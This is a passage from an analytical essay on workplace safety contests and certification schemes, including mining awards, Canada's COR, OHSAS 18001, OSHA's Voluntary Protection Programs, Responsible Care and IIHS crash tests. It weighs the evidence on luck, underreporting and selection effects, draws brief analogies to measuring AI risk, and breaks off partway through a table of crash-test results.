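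### Safer mines or different mines?

*National Safety Competition of 1937* (Adams, Lawrence and Getzin, 1938) reports that the accident rate among entrants fell by 62% between 1925 and 1937. Most of the 1937 entrants had taken part for several years, so newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The fall in the injury rate didn't last through the 1940s. *The National Safety Competitions of 1944-47* (Moyer, Schuster and colleagues, 1949) reported a rate in 1946 at least a quarter higher than in 1937. It described mines that had lost skilled workers to the army and to better-paid war industries, and that struggled to repair worn-out machinery. The trophy was still on offer, but it evidently couldn't make up for these problems. The rate then fell again, to a record low of 18.3 injuries per million hours in 1957, which entrants matched in 1959 (Machisak, 1961, *The National Safety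 Competition Of 1959*).

| Year | Mines and quarries entered | Average hours worked per entrant | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 311 | 343,000 | 66.3 |
| 1937 | 318 | – | below 40 |
| 1946 | 494 | – | 50.6 |
| 1947 | 476 | 337,000 | 42.2 |
| 1959 | 672 | – | 18.3 |
| 1962 | 910 | 146,000 | – |

The contest had almost twice as many entrants in the early 1960s as in the 1940s, and the average entrant was less than half as big. If many of the newcomers were quarries, which tend to have fewer injuries than underground mines, the average injury rate would have fallen even without any mine becoming safer.

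We can partly check the trend against mines in general. The nonfatal injury rate at all underground mines other than coal mines fell by about 4% a year, from 53.6 per million hours in 1950 to 40.1 in 1957, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which now regulates American mines. The rate among contest entrants fell by about 8% a year between 1947 and 1957. This is probably the best statistical evidence in the contest's favour, but the two groups differ considerably, because the contest also included coal mines and quarries.

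Entrants also had lower injury rates than other mines. Their rate of 18.3 in 1957 was less than half that of underground non-coal mines. Non-coal surface mines, including open pits, had a rate of 28.3 in 1950, according to MSHA. *Injury Experience In The Metallic Mineral Industries, 1961-63* (Moyer, 1967) reports an average of 25.6 for metal mines and mills in the early 1960s. But companies chose whether to enter, and those with poor records had little reason to do so, so this selection alone could explain the gap.

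Many of the worst mines could not have entered, because a mine needed at least 25 men underground or in the pit. Smaller mines got no ranking or certificate, and the contest put no pressure on them unless their owners were impressed by what larger neighbours were doing.

### Clean years by luck

Suppose a site with 100 workers averages three injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the chance of a year with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Among 20 identical sites, the chance that at least one has no injuries that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An organiser would probably give that site a prize and ask its manager to explain the result, even though its expected number of injuries for the next year is still three.

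Luck can also hide a real difference in safety. If one site averages three injuries a year and another averages two, the safer site will have fewer injuries in 59% of years, the two will tie in 17%, and the more dangerous site will win in 25%. Counting injuries over five years reduces that last chance to about 14%, but firms then have to wait five years for a prize. In the tournament model, this noise reduces effort.

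In the American contest of 1962, 415 of the 910 entrants had no disabling injuries (Moyer (1964), *The National Safety Competition Of 1962*). If every entrant had been of average size and had the 1959 injury rate, only about 62 would have had none. Many of the 415 may well have been unusually safe, but small entrants are also much more likely to have no injuries by chance. The rules of the 1940s let a mine compete with as few as 30,000 hours (Adams and Lawrence (1943), *National Safety Competition of 1942*). At the 1959 rate, a mine that small would have a 58% chance of a year with no disabling injuries, even if it were no safer than average.

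The Bureau's tie-break was a sensible response to this. A mine with 500 workers and the usual three injuries per 100 workers would average 15 injuries a year, and its chance of having none is about one in three million. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain a large mine's report of no injuries. Either the mine is much safer than average or somebody has left injuries out. The disadvantage is that small mines can hardly ever win a tie, however careful they are.

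The Sentinels of Safety awards still exist, now with separate classes for small and large mines. Mining Connection's *Leaders in Mine Safety Honored by NMA* (2025) reports that 20 operations won for working the most hours in 2024 without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). A mine needs only 4,000 hours to be considered, about what two full-time workers put in over a year. American mines averaged 1.74 reportable injuries per 200,000 hours in 2025, according to EHS Today's *MSHA Announces Low Mining Injury Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, a two-person mine has a 97% chance of having no reportable injuries in a year.

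Counting days lost instead of injuries makes the score even less stable. Moyer's figures for metal mines in the early 1960s imply that the Bureau counted each death as about 6,000 lost days, so one death hurt a mine's score as much as 600 injuries that each kept a worker home for ten days. Deaths are so rare at any one mine that a score dominated by them depends heavily on chance, even though it is reasonable to treat a death as far worse than a sprain.

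Hallowell and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with real construction data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked that need more than first aid. Using 17 years of records, they concluded that chance explains 96% to 98% of the changes in this rate.

Injury rates can still be informative, but how much chance affects them depends on the size of the firm and the length of the period. A firm with 10,000 workers that expects 300 injuries a year will typically record about 17 more or fewer than that, or 6%. If its count falls by a third, something has probably changed. If a firm with 100 workers goes from three injuries to two, its count has also fallen by a third, but the numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

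### Injuries that never reach the record

When injury counts are low, hiding one injury can win the contest. A supervisor might persuade a worker to report a back injury as a weekend accident, or a worker might keep quiet about an injury so that his crew doesn't lose a prize. In a contest that counts lost days, a firm can also improve its score by bringing an injured worker back early to sit in the office. None of this makes the site safer, and it deprives managers of information about what went wrong.

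*Testing a Better Recognition Tool* (2013) warns that prizes for low injury counts can reduce reporting instead of injuries, especially when one person's injury disqualifies the whole group from the reward. The Harvard and Northeastern team behind B-SAFE, a programme that rewarded Boston building sites for good conditions, gave this risk as a reason for abandoning such prizes.

Builders leave many injuries out of their official logs. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the logs of 38 contractors on a large American construction project with a separate record of injuries there. Contractors with a good safety climate had left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 81% for those with a poor safety climate.

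The difference between those two figures damages a contest more than the omissions themselves, since the ranking would not change if every firm left out half its injuries. Suppose a careful firm has 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and a careless one has 6. If the careful firm omits 47% of its injuries and the careless one omits 81%, they report rates of 1.06 and 1.14. The careless firm injures workers at three times the rate but reports almost the same rate, and it would win if it omitted slightly more.

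Probst and colleagues didn't study prizes, though, so their results don't show that contests cause concealment. For its 2012 report *Workplace Safety and Health*, the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of whether safety incentives affect injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told the office that rewards for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. I find the experts' view more plausible than the two null results, because concealment is hard to detect and the motive is obvious. But we don't know how much of the concealment comes from prizes rather than from fear of dismissal, higher insurance premiums or paperwork.

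The rules for the American mining award have improved on this point. Under MSHA's *Revised Rules Governing the Sentinels of Safety Program*, the agency picks winners using injury reports that the law already requires from every mine, and it may audit a mine before giving it an award. A false report is therefore a legal offence as well as cheating. However, the rules don't count injuries to independent contractors unless they are fatal, so a mine could improve its chances by hiring outside firms for its most dangerous jobs.

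### A survey that found benefits

*Safety Incentives* (Goodrum and Gangwar, 2004) provides some of the best evidence that rewards work. Its survey covered 165 American construction companies, mostly in the Midwest and Southeast, 59% of which had a safety incentive programme in 2001. These programmes reward workers within a firm, so they are not contests between firms, but many use the same injury counts.

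| Cases per 200,000 hours, 2001 | With incentives | Without incentives | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries | 1.45 | 4.99 | Unlikely |
| Injuries leading to restricted work | 1.26 | 2.53 | Borderline |
| All recordable injuries | 4.20 | 5.46 | Easily |

The lost-time rate was 71% lower at firms with incentives, but the rate for all recordable injuries was only 23% lower, roughly as one would expect if these firms had almost as many injuries as the others but got people back to work faster. However, if they had done this by moving injured workers to lighter duties, they should have had more cases of restricted work, and they had fewer. So the use of lighter duties probably doesn't explain the result.

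Another detail is slight evidence against concealment. The 38 firms that rewarded only low injury counts reported more recordable injuries than the 28 that rewarded only safe behaviour, 5.06 against 4.06. If rewarding low counts led to widespread hiding of injuries, the first group should have reported fewer. However, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Goodrum and Gangwar also looked at changes over time, which is better evidence than a comparison in a single year. Between 1999 and 2001, the lost-time rate fell by 1.02 at firms that had incentives in 2000 and rose by 1.41 at firms that didn't. But half the companies surveyed had fewer than 67 workers, and at a firm with 67 workers a single lost-time injury raises the rate by about 1.5. The average firm without incentives was also smaller, doing $21 million of business a year against $101 million for the average firm with them,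 so its rate probably varied more from year to year.

An insurance measure gives a less encouraging result. American insurers charge each firm according to its injury claims over the previous three years, compared with the industry average. In 2001, firms that had started incentives by 1997 scored 0.73 and the others scored 0.85, where a lower score means a better safety record. But the two groups' scores had changed by similar amounts since 1997, so the firms with incentives had not clearly improved more than the others. The selection effect would produce the same pattern.

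Of 252 workers surveyed, 42% rated the programmes' overall value in the highest category, compared with 5% of the managers who ran them. Only 4% of the workers' answers about disadvantages mentioned unreported injuries. That is reassuring, but the employers handed out and collected the forms, so a worker who had hidden an injury might not have wanted to mention it.

Incentives may well have prevented some serious injuries at these firms, but the survey can't show how many. It doesn't support the view that every reward for a low injury count is a fraud.

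### Accident rates in tenders

A trophy is a mild reward. Injury counts become much more important to a firm when clients use them to decide who gets work.

Suppose a client refuses bids from any builder that had more than 2 injuries per 100 workers last year. A firm with 50 workers can then have at most one injury. If its true rate is 3 per 100, which should disqualify it, it will still pass in 56% of years. A safer firm of the same size with a true rate of 2 per 100, which should pass, will fail in 26% of years. The rule works far better for a firm with 1,000 workers, which will pass in only about 4% of years if its true rate is 3 per 100.

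The small firm with two injuries also has a very strong reason to hide one of them. It may lose most of next year's work if it reports both, and its owner may reasonably feel that the firm was just unlucky. Unlike a trophy, such a rule punishes the worst firms, but the punishment depends on the injuries they report.

South Korea has used accident rates in public tenders, and since 2014 it has also given bidders credit for trying to prevent accidents. *Suggestion of an Improved Evaluation Method of Construction Companies’ Industrial Accident Prevention* (Kang, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes this second scheme. A state agency scores firms out of 100 for things such as the employer's safety training, site inspections by its managers and the share of its safety staff who have permanent jobs. A firm with at least 50 points gets a bonus of up to one point when it tries to qualify for a public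 contract.

An advantage of this bonus is that hiding injuries doesn't help a firm earn it. But it rewards activities such as training sessions, which don't necessarily prevent falls, and firms seem to have learned how to collect the points. The average score rose from about 63 to 69 between 2014 and 2019. Kang and colleagues suggest that firms may have become more competent, or that the test may have become worse at distinguishing between firms as they got used to it. Over the same period, accident and death rates in Korean construction did not improve significantly.

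The scheme also missed most of the firms that needed it. Only the 1,000 highest-ranked of about 13,000 general contractors could take part, and fewer than half of those did. The largest firms were the keenest, with participants that had big sites averaging 71 points and the rest averaging 49, just too few for a bonus. Because about 12,000 firms couldn't enter, the scheme was never likely to have much effect on the national accident rate. The flat rate therefore doesn't show that the scheme failed among the firms it reached, but it does suggest that the scheme did little to raise the lowest safety standards in the industry.

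### Low counts before a disaster

The most serious weakness of injury counts is that they mostly measure common accidents. A mine can reduce its many crushed fingers and twisted knees with gloves, tidy walkways and better tools, but these don't prevent methane explosions.

This problem appeared early in the mining contest. Entrants' accident frequency fell almost steadily over the first 11 years, but explosions in 1930 and 1934 killed many miners (Adams, Lawrence and White (1936), in *The National Safety Competition of 1935*). The same thing happened across the American coal industry in 1968, when mines had 9,639 nonfatal injuries, the fewest since records began in 1930, yet two disasters killed 87 men (Moyer (1972), in *Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1968*). The larger disaster, at Farmington in West Virginia, helped persuade Congress to pass a much stricter mine safety law the following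 year.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, also in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. Coal mining deaths rose from 18 in 2009 to 48 in 2010 (National Mining Association, 2024), while the injury rate for coal fell from 3.69 to 3.43 per 200,000 hours, the lowest it had ever been. Federal investigators later found that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had kept two sets of books and had left hazards out of the one it showed to inspectors.

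Two weeks after Upper Big Branch, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time accident. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day and had congratulated the crew on this record, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the spill. Transocean later told its shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety.

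After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

These cases don't show that low injury counts make disasters more likely. People remember Deepwater Horizon's seven clean years because a disaster followed, while rigs with similar records and no disaster are rarely written about. A fair test would compare the disaster rates of many firms with good and bad injury records. Hallowell and colleagues made a similar comparison for deaths in general and found no discernible link between a firm's recordable injury rate and its fatal accidents. Because deaths are rare, they could have missed a weak link.

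National figures for mining also suggest that injury rates can fall without death rates falling. Between 2011–2013 and 2021–2023, the average injury rate at American mines fell by 28%, while the death rate rose slightly. The number of deaths fell from 114 to 108, but hours worked fell by a larger proportion. Mines may have prevented minor injuries more successfully than fatal ones, or they may have reported a smaller share of minor injuries, which are much easier to leave out than deaths.

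A contest can therefore go wrong in the same way as Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus for punctuality. Where the main dangers are falls and crushed hands, an injury count at least covers them, and pooling several years or many sites makes it fairly informative. Where the main danger is an explosion that happens once in decades, organisers would do better to score preventive measures such as working gas detectors, tested valves and repairs done on time. A contest that counted AI models' everyday failures would likewise be a poor measure of the risk of rare, severe ones.

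## Certified firms compared with uncertified firms

A safety certificate usually depends on how a firm manages safety, for example whether it trains its workers, checks its equipment and investigates accidents. Luck and unreported injuries therefore affect certification less than they affect a contest over injury counts. The main difficulty for researchers is the selection effect. Firms choose whether to apply, so those that do may already differ from the rest. Dyreborg and colleagues found the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion, but several larger studies of certificates and workplace injuries have appeared since.

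### Separating the certificate from the firm

Researchers have four main ways of dealing with the selection effect:

- Matching pairs certified firms with uncertified firms of similar size in the same industry. It can't allow for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much the owner cares about safety.
- A before-and-after comparison with controls, also called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at uncertified firms from the change at certified ones. If injuries per 100 workers fall from 4 to 3 at certified firms and from 5 to 4.5 at the others, the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.5.
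- Fixed effects give every firm its own baseline, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant. The estimate then comes only from firms that joined or left during the study.
- An instrumental variable is something that pushes a firm to join but affects its safety in no other way. Good ones are hard to find.

Matching, controls and fixed effects cannot reliably separate the effect of certification from that of other changes a firm makes at the same time, such as hiring a keen safety manager.

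### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

The Certificate of Recognition, or COR, began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s, and most Canadian provinces now have a version. To get one, a firm normally has to score at least 80% in an audit of its safety management. In Alberta, an outside auditor checks the firm every three years, and the firm audits itself in the two years between.

Certified firms in Alberta can get up to 20% off their workers' compensation premiums if they keep the cost of claims low enough. Some large construction and oil companies also refuse bids from contractors without a certificate. By 2016, certified firms employed 47% of Alberta's workforce.

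McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones and compared how their injury rates changed up to 2015. Before certification, the two groups had almost the same rate of lost-time injuries. Certification was then associated with a rate 14% lower than expected from the uncertified firms (95% confidence interval 12% to 17%).

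However, the rate of all disabling injuries, which includes those that put a worker on lighter duties, was only 3% lower. If a firm had 100 disabling injuries, half of which kept somebody off work, a 14% fall in lost-time injuries would mean seven fewer, while a 3% fall in all disabling injuries would mean three fewer. The other four workers would still be injured, but would be on lighter duties instead of off work.

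McLeod and colleagues think that better arrangements for returning to work explain part of the result. The premium discount encourages such arrangements because it rewards low claim costs, whether a firm prevents injuries or gets injured people back to work sooner. The figures for 2011 to 2015 are more encouraging, with lost-time injuries 21% lower and disabling injuries 13% lower.

Evidence from British Columbia also suggests that COR firms prevented some injuries. An earlier study by McLeod's group found that certified construction firms there had 12% fewer injuries leading to disability or death than the controls would predict, and 16% fewer serious injuries. Light duties are a less plausible explanation for the fall in serious injuries, because few seriously injured workers can do office work the next day. But certified firms in the province had no fewer injuries that needed only medical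 treatment, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*.

Alberta has a separate version of the certificate for employers with up to ten workers, and McLeod and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on injuries. Almost half of the small firms' audits resulted in a perfect score, and firms with higher scores were no safer than those with lower scores.

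At larger firms, by contrast, higher audit scores were associated with fewer injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that construction firms in British Columbia that just reached the pass mark of 80% had clearly higher injury rates than those that scored above 95%. The audit score therefore reflects real differences in safety. But a client who asks only for the certificate treats a firm that scored 80% the same as one that scored 100%, so the lower-scoring firm has little reason to keep improving.

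### OHSAS 18001 and ISO 45001

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work. Certifiers confirmed that a workplace followed the required procedures. The standard set no maximum injury rate, so a dangerous workplace with good paperwork could in principle pass.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested this in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* by combining records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces that adopted the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces, and their numbers fell further after certification. Selection therefore explained only part of the difference.

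According to BSI, a company that sells the certificates, injuries at certified workplaces fell 20% relative to matched workplaces without a certificate, and the fall held for injuries of every severity. If the figures are right, this is better evidence of prevention than the COR results, because bringing injured people back to work sooner would not reduce the number of minor injuries.

A change of management could still explain part of the fall. The injury data also rely on employers' own records, and Probst and colleagues showed how incomplete those can be. I therefore treat 20% as a plausible estimate of what certification and the effort around it achieve together. BSI also applies the result to ISO 45001, which is reasonable because the standards are so similar, but Viswanathan and colleagues studied only the older standard.

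### Figures from the associations that run the schemes

The Infrastructure Health and Safety Association (IHSA), which runs COR in Ontario, calls the certificate a "guaranteed way to make a safer workplace" in *28% safer workplaces with COR®*. IHSA also funded the study behind the claim, according to the construction news service ConstructConnect.

Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones for the years 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell by 28% more at the certified firms, and severe injuries by 20% more, but injuries without lost time did not fall relative to those at uncertified firms. The researchers found no effect at small firms or outside construction, and warned that unmeasured selection might explain some of the result in construction. IHSA nevertheless promised in its headline that certification would make any workplace 28% safer.

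Many associations have no matched study to cite. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association, compares the injury rates of firms in its STEP safety programme with the industry average. The selection effect alone could make these firms look safer. They may also be larger than the average builder or do less dangerous work.

Comparing a scheme's best members with the average is even less informative. Suppose 1,000 identical firms each average three injuries a year, and an association gives its top grade to those with fewer than nine injuries over three years. About 456 firms would qualify by luck alone, and their injury rate for those years would be 29% below average. They would be no safer than the other firms, and would average three injuries each the following year.

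Luck of this kind doesn't last, so it can't explain why a scheme's members have low injury rates year after year. Selection can, because careful firms usually stay careful. To show that membership reduces injuries, an association would need each firm's injury rates from before it joined, and the rates over the same years for similar firms that stayed out. It should also keep counting firms that drop out, because losing the members with the highest rates lowers the scheme's average even if no firm becomes safer.

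### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The American government has relied on similar figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, started the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety. Its staff visit each applicant for about four days, and workplaces that qualify no longer face routine inspections. OSHA officials defended the programs by pointing out that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages.

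However, a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to join the scheme, so members would tend to have good records even if it did nothing. In its 2009 report *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out that OSHA had never compared members with similar non-member workplaces. OSHA had paid for one evaluation, but only 34% of members completed its questionnaire, and nobody checked their answers.

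The reported injury rates were also unreliable. In 35% of the cases GAO could check, the rate a workplace had reported differed from the one OSHA's staff recorded on their visit. One workplace reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the scheme's limits on injury rates to press workers not to report injuries.

OSHA rarely forced members out. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 people died at 30 member workplaces. Here is what happened to the workplaces' membership:

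| Outcome | Workplaces |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until the next scheduled review | 17 |
| Stayed in on a one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| OSHA had not finished investigating | 3 |

One member that stayed in the scheme had three fatal accidents. Another kept the highest status even though inspectors had found seven serious violations connected with a death. A fatal accident can happen at a well-run workplace, so expelling every member that has one would be too harsh. But GAO also found that 12% of members had an average injury rate above their industry's, and one kept its top status despite being above it for at least five years.

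OSHA was expanding the scheme at the time and gave its regional offices targets for recruiting new members. The number of member workplaces more than doubled in five years, to 2,174 in 2008. A regional office with a target to meet has a reason not to be too strict, even though it collects no fees. In August 2009, OSHA's acting head, Barab, responded to GAO's report by ordering the regional offices to tighten their procedures (*Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

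This doesn't show that the scheme failed to prevent injuries, because nobody had measured its effect. But it was unlikely to do much for the worst workplaces, since only about one in 4,000 American workplaces belonged to it. GAO also warned that running the scheme took staff away from enforcing the law at other workplaces.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care program at the end of the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt it. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but never did.

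*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using public reports of toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation program, the reverse of the usual selection effect. This may be because they had the most to gain from looking responsible.

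Members then improved no faster than other firms, and possibly more slowly. Their slower progress was statistically significant in an ordinary regression, but not when King and Lenox added fixed effects. The fixed-effects estimate isn't very precise, because few firms joined or left during the study, but it doesn't support the idea that joining made firms cleaner.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that plants whose owners took part polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Their instrumental variables included the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at the company's plant in Louisiana. The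 method would be less reliable if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reported raw figures showing that air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at Responsible Care members' plants and by only 2.6% at others. They found no benefit from membership after correcting for selection and for differences between the plants.

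Responsible Care appears to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the scheme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69% of them. When they used matching instead of instrumental variables, they estimated only 0.66, or about 15% on the same base. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. The scheme did not yet require outside audits at the time.

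The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies mostly acted in their own interest. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, while toxic smoke mainly harms the neighbours.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the scheme began. This benefited careful companies, but it also gave them less reason to pressure careless ones.

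### What changed when outside audits came in

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other companies could check whether a member had suitable management systems, but they didn't look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in which campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, two years into peer review, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

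In 2005, the association began to require audits by independent, accredited firms. If self-assessment had been the main problem, members should then have started to improve faster than other companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, particularly the one on accidents, which are rare.

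I see two likely reasons for the disappointing results. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution and safety, not whether its emissions had fallen. And by the time the audits began, the law already required every chemical company to do much of what the auditors looked for. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the law covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

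### What the more successful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who checks | Main reward | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COR, larger firms | Outside auditor every three years | Cheaper insurance, access to contracts | Fewer lost-time injuries |
| OHSAS 18001 | Outside certifier | Approval by buyers | About 20% fewer injuries |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Government staff, every few years | No routine inspections | Unknown |
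| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself, later also its peers | Membership and reputation | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditor | Membership and reputation | No detectable further change |

Outside audits look useful but not sufficient. COR and OHSAS 18001 both had them, but adding them to Responsible Care made no visible difference. The audit also has to distinguish good firms from bad ones, which COR's audit did for larger firms but not for the smallest. Even among larger firms in Alberta, results varied with the body that ran the audit. Certificates from the construction association were associated with 11% fewer lost-time injuries in construction, while those from the energy industry's association showed no effect in any industry. This may be because many of the energy firms without COR, which served as the comparison group, had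 a rival certificate.

Financial rewards probably help, but none of these studies separates their effect from that of the rest of the scheme. COR gives firms a reason to stay certified that Responsible Care did not, because certification brings a discount and counts in bidding. But injuries also fell after OHSAS 18001 certification, which carried no standard rebate, and a discount tied to claims rewards firms for clever claims management as well as for preventing injuries.

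The evidence on expulsion is weaker still. King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care failed because it had no real penalties, and they suggest that informed outsiders should impose them, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other. Their argument is plausible, and the Voluntary Protection Programs show how reluctant an organiser can be to remove members. But none of these schemes expelled enough firms for anyone to compare those that faced a serious threat of expulsion with those that didn't.

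The results fit at least as well with another explanation, that certification helps firms make safety improvements that are already in their interest but does little where safety mainly benefits outsiders. The improvements were in injuries and accidents, which lose a firm money and workers, while the clearest failure was in pollution, which mostly harms other people. If so, certification would reduce AI failures that annoy customers more readily than it would reduce catastrophic risks.

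### Firms that never joined

The Institute for Work & Health notes that injury rates also fell at uncertified firms in Alberta and British Columbia, but the COR studies can't show whether competition from certified rivals caused the decline.

A before-and-after comparison with uncertified firms would hide any effect that certification had on the uncertified firms themselves. Suppose injury rates at uncertified firms fell by 20%, and certification lowered rates at certified firms by another 14%, for a total fall of about 31%. The comparison would count only the extra 14% as the effect of certification. The 20% might have come from better machinery, new laws or a fear of losing contracts to certified rivals. If it came from that fear, certification reduced injuries by much more than the estimate suggests.

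King and Lenox estimate that after Responsible Care began in the chemical industry, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. They suggest that the scheme may have directed the attention of campaigners and others towards the firms outside it. If so, the scheme sped up improvement mainly among firms that hadn't joined.

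But King and Lenox had no other industry for comparison, and other changes could explain the improvement even if the scheme had no effect. Companies had only recently begun to report their toxic emissions publicly, and new laws were covering more and more of Responsible Care's requirements.

Li and colleagues found that members no longer had a significant advantage over non-members on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that either the scheme had worked only in its early years or other companies had caught up, possibly by learning from members. The gap between members and non-members would look the same in both cases, although only the second would be a success.

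Participants at an American workshop on environmental certificates mostly doubted that certificates transform whole markets. *The Landscape of Certification Schemes* (2010), the National Research Council's report on the discussion, describes a "parallel universe" in which the best producers keep improving while the rest of the market stays as it was. Participants knew, but only from anecdotes, of some property developers who made their buildings greener without paying for a certificate.

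A better test would compare firms that never got certified in places or trades where certification spread early with those in similar places or trades where it spread late. If certified rivals led these firms to improve, their injuries should have fallen sooner where certification spread sooner. McLeod and colleagues matched firms within the same industry, so their results can't show whether this happened. They also excluded firms with less than three years of records, which removed about a third of the uncertified firms in Alberta. Some of the least safe builders may well be among the firms that open and close within that time.

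## Ratings by a scorer that firms do not choose

A dangerous builder can avoid being assessed for a safety certificate by not applying for one, but two American scorers are much harder to avoid. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes new cars into barriers and publishes the results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every commercial US nuclear plant and shows the grades to the heads of all the companies that run the plants.

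| | Crash tests (IIHS) | Nuclear inspections (INPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the scorer | Car insurers | The nuclear companies, jointly |
| Who sees the scores | Everyone | Chief executives, site managers, the insurer, the regulator |
| What a bad score can cost | Sales | Embarrassment, higher premiums, at worst a shutdown |
| Legal minimum underneath | Federal vehicle standards | A federal operating licence |

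### A harder crash test

The insurers that fund IIHS have to pay when people get hurt, so they want safer cars. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the crash tests that the law requires. It must follow a lengthy policy process to change them, whereas IIHS can toughen its tests more easily, according to Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award*. In Europe, Euro NCAP publishes similar ratings.

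IIHS began rating cars in 1995 with a test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. By 2012 virtually every new car earned the top grade, so the test gave makers no further reason to improve. But frontal crashes still killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of cars with good ratings. In nearly a quarter of these crashes, only a corner of the car had hit something, according to a 2009 IIHS study described by Automotive Addicts.

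IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test in 2012, in which only 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. This crash is harder to survive because the barrier often misses the strong rails at the front of the car, so the cabin absorbs most of the force. IIHS grades each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how far the structure pushes into the cabin, what the dummy's sensors record, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

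Eight of the first 11 cars in the IIHS small overlap crash test, all luxury models, were rated marginal or poor. IIHS had told makers how the test would work. By the end of 2012, Subaru, Volkswagen, Nissan and Ford had changed cars already in production, according to *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012). Other makers took longer. Michigan Public's *Many cars still having trouble with IIHS small overlap crash test* (2014) reported that only one of 12 small cars was rated good and five were rated acceptable.

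When the test began, about 10% of the cars IIHS tested were rated good and 40% poor. By mid-2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. By 2023 virtually all the cars tested were rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Few of the contests and certificates in earlier sections improved the worst performers as much. However, these figures cover only new cars, and people drive old ones for many years.

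### Fewer deaths

In the same 2023 study, IIHS compared its ratings with what happened to drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. It adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver demographics.

| Small overlap rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor-rated car |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower |

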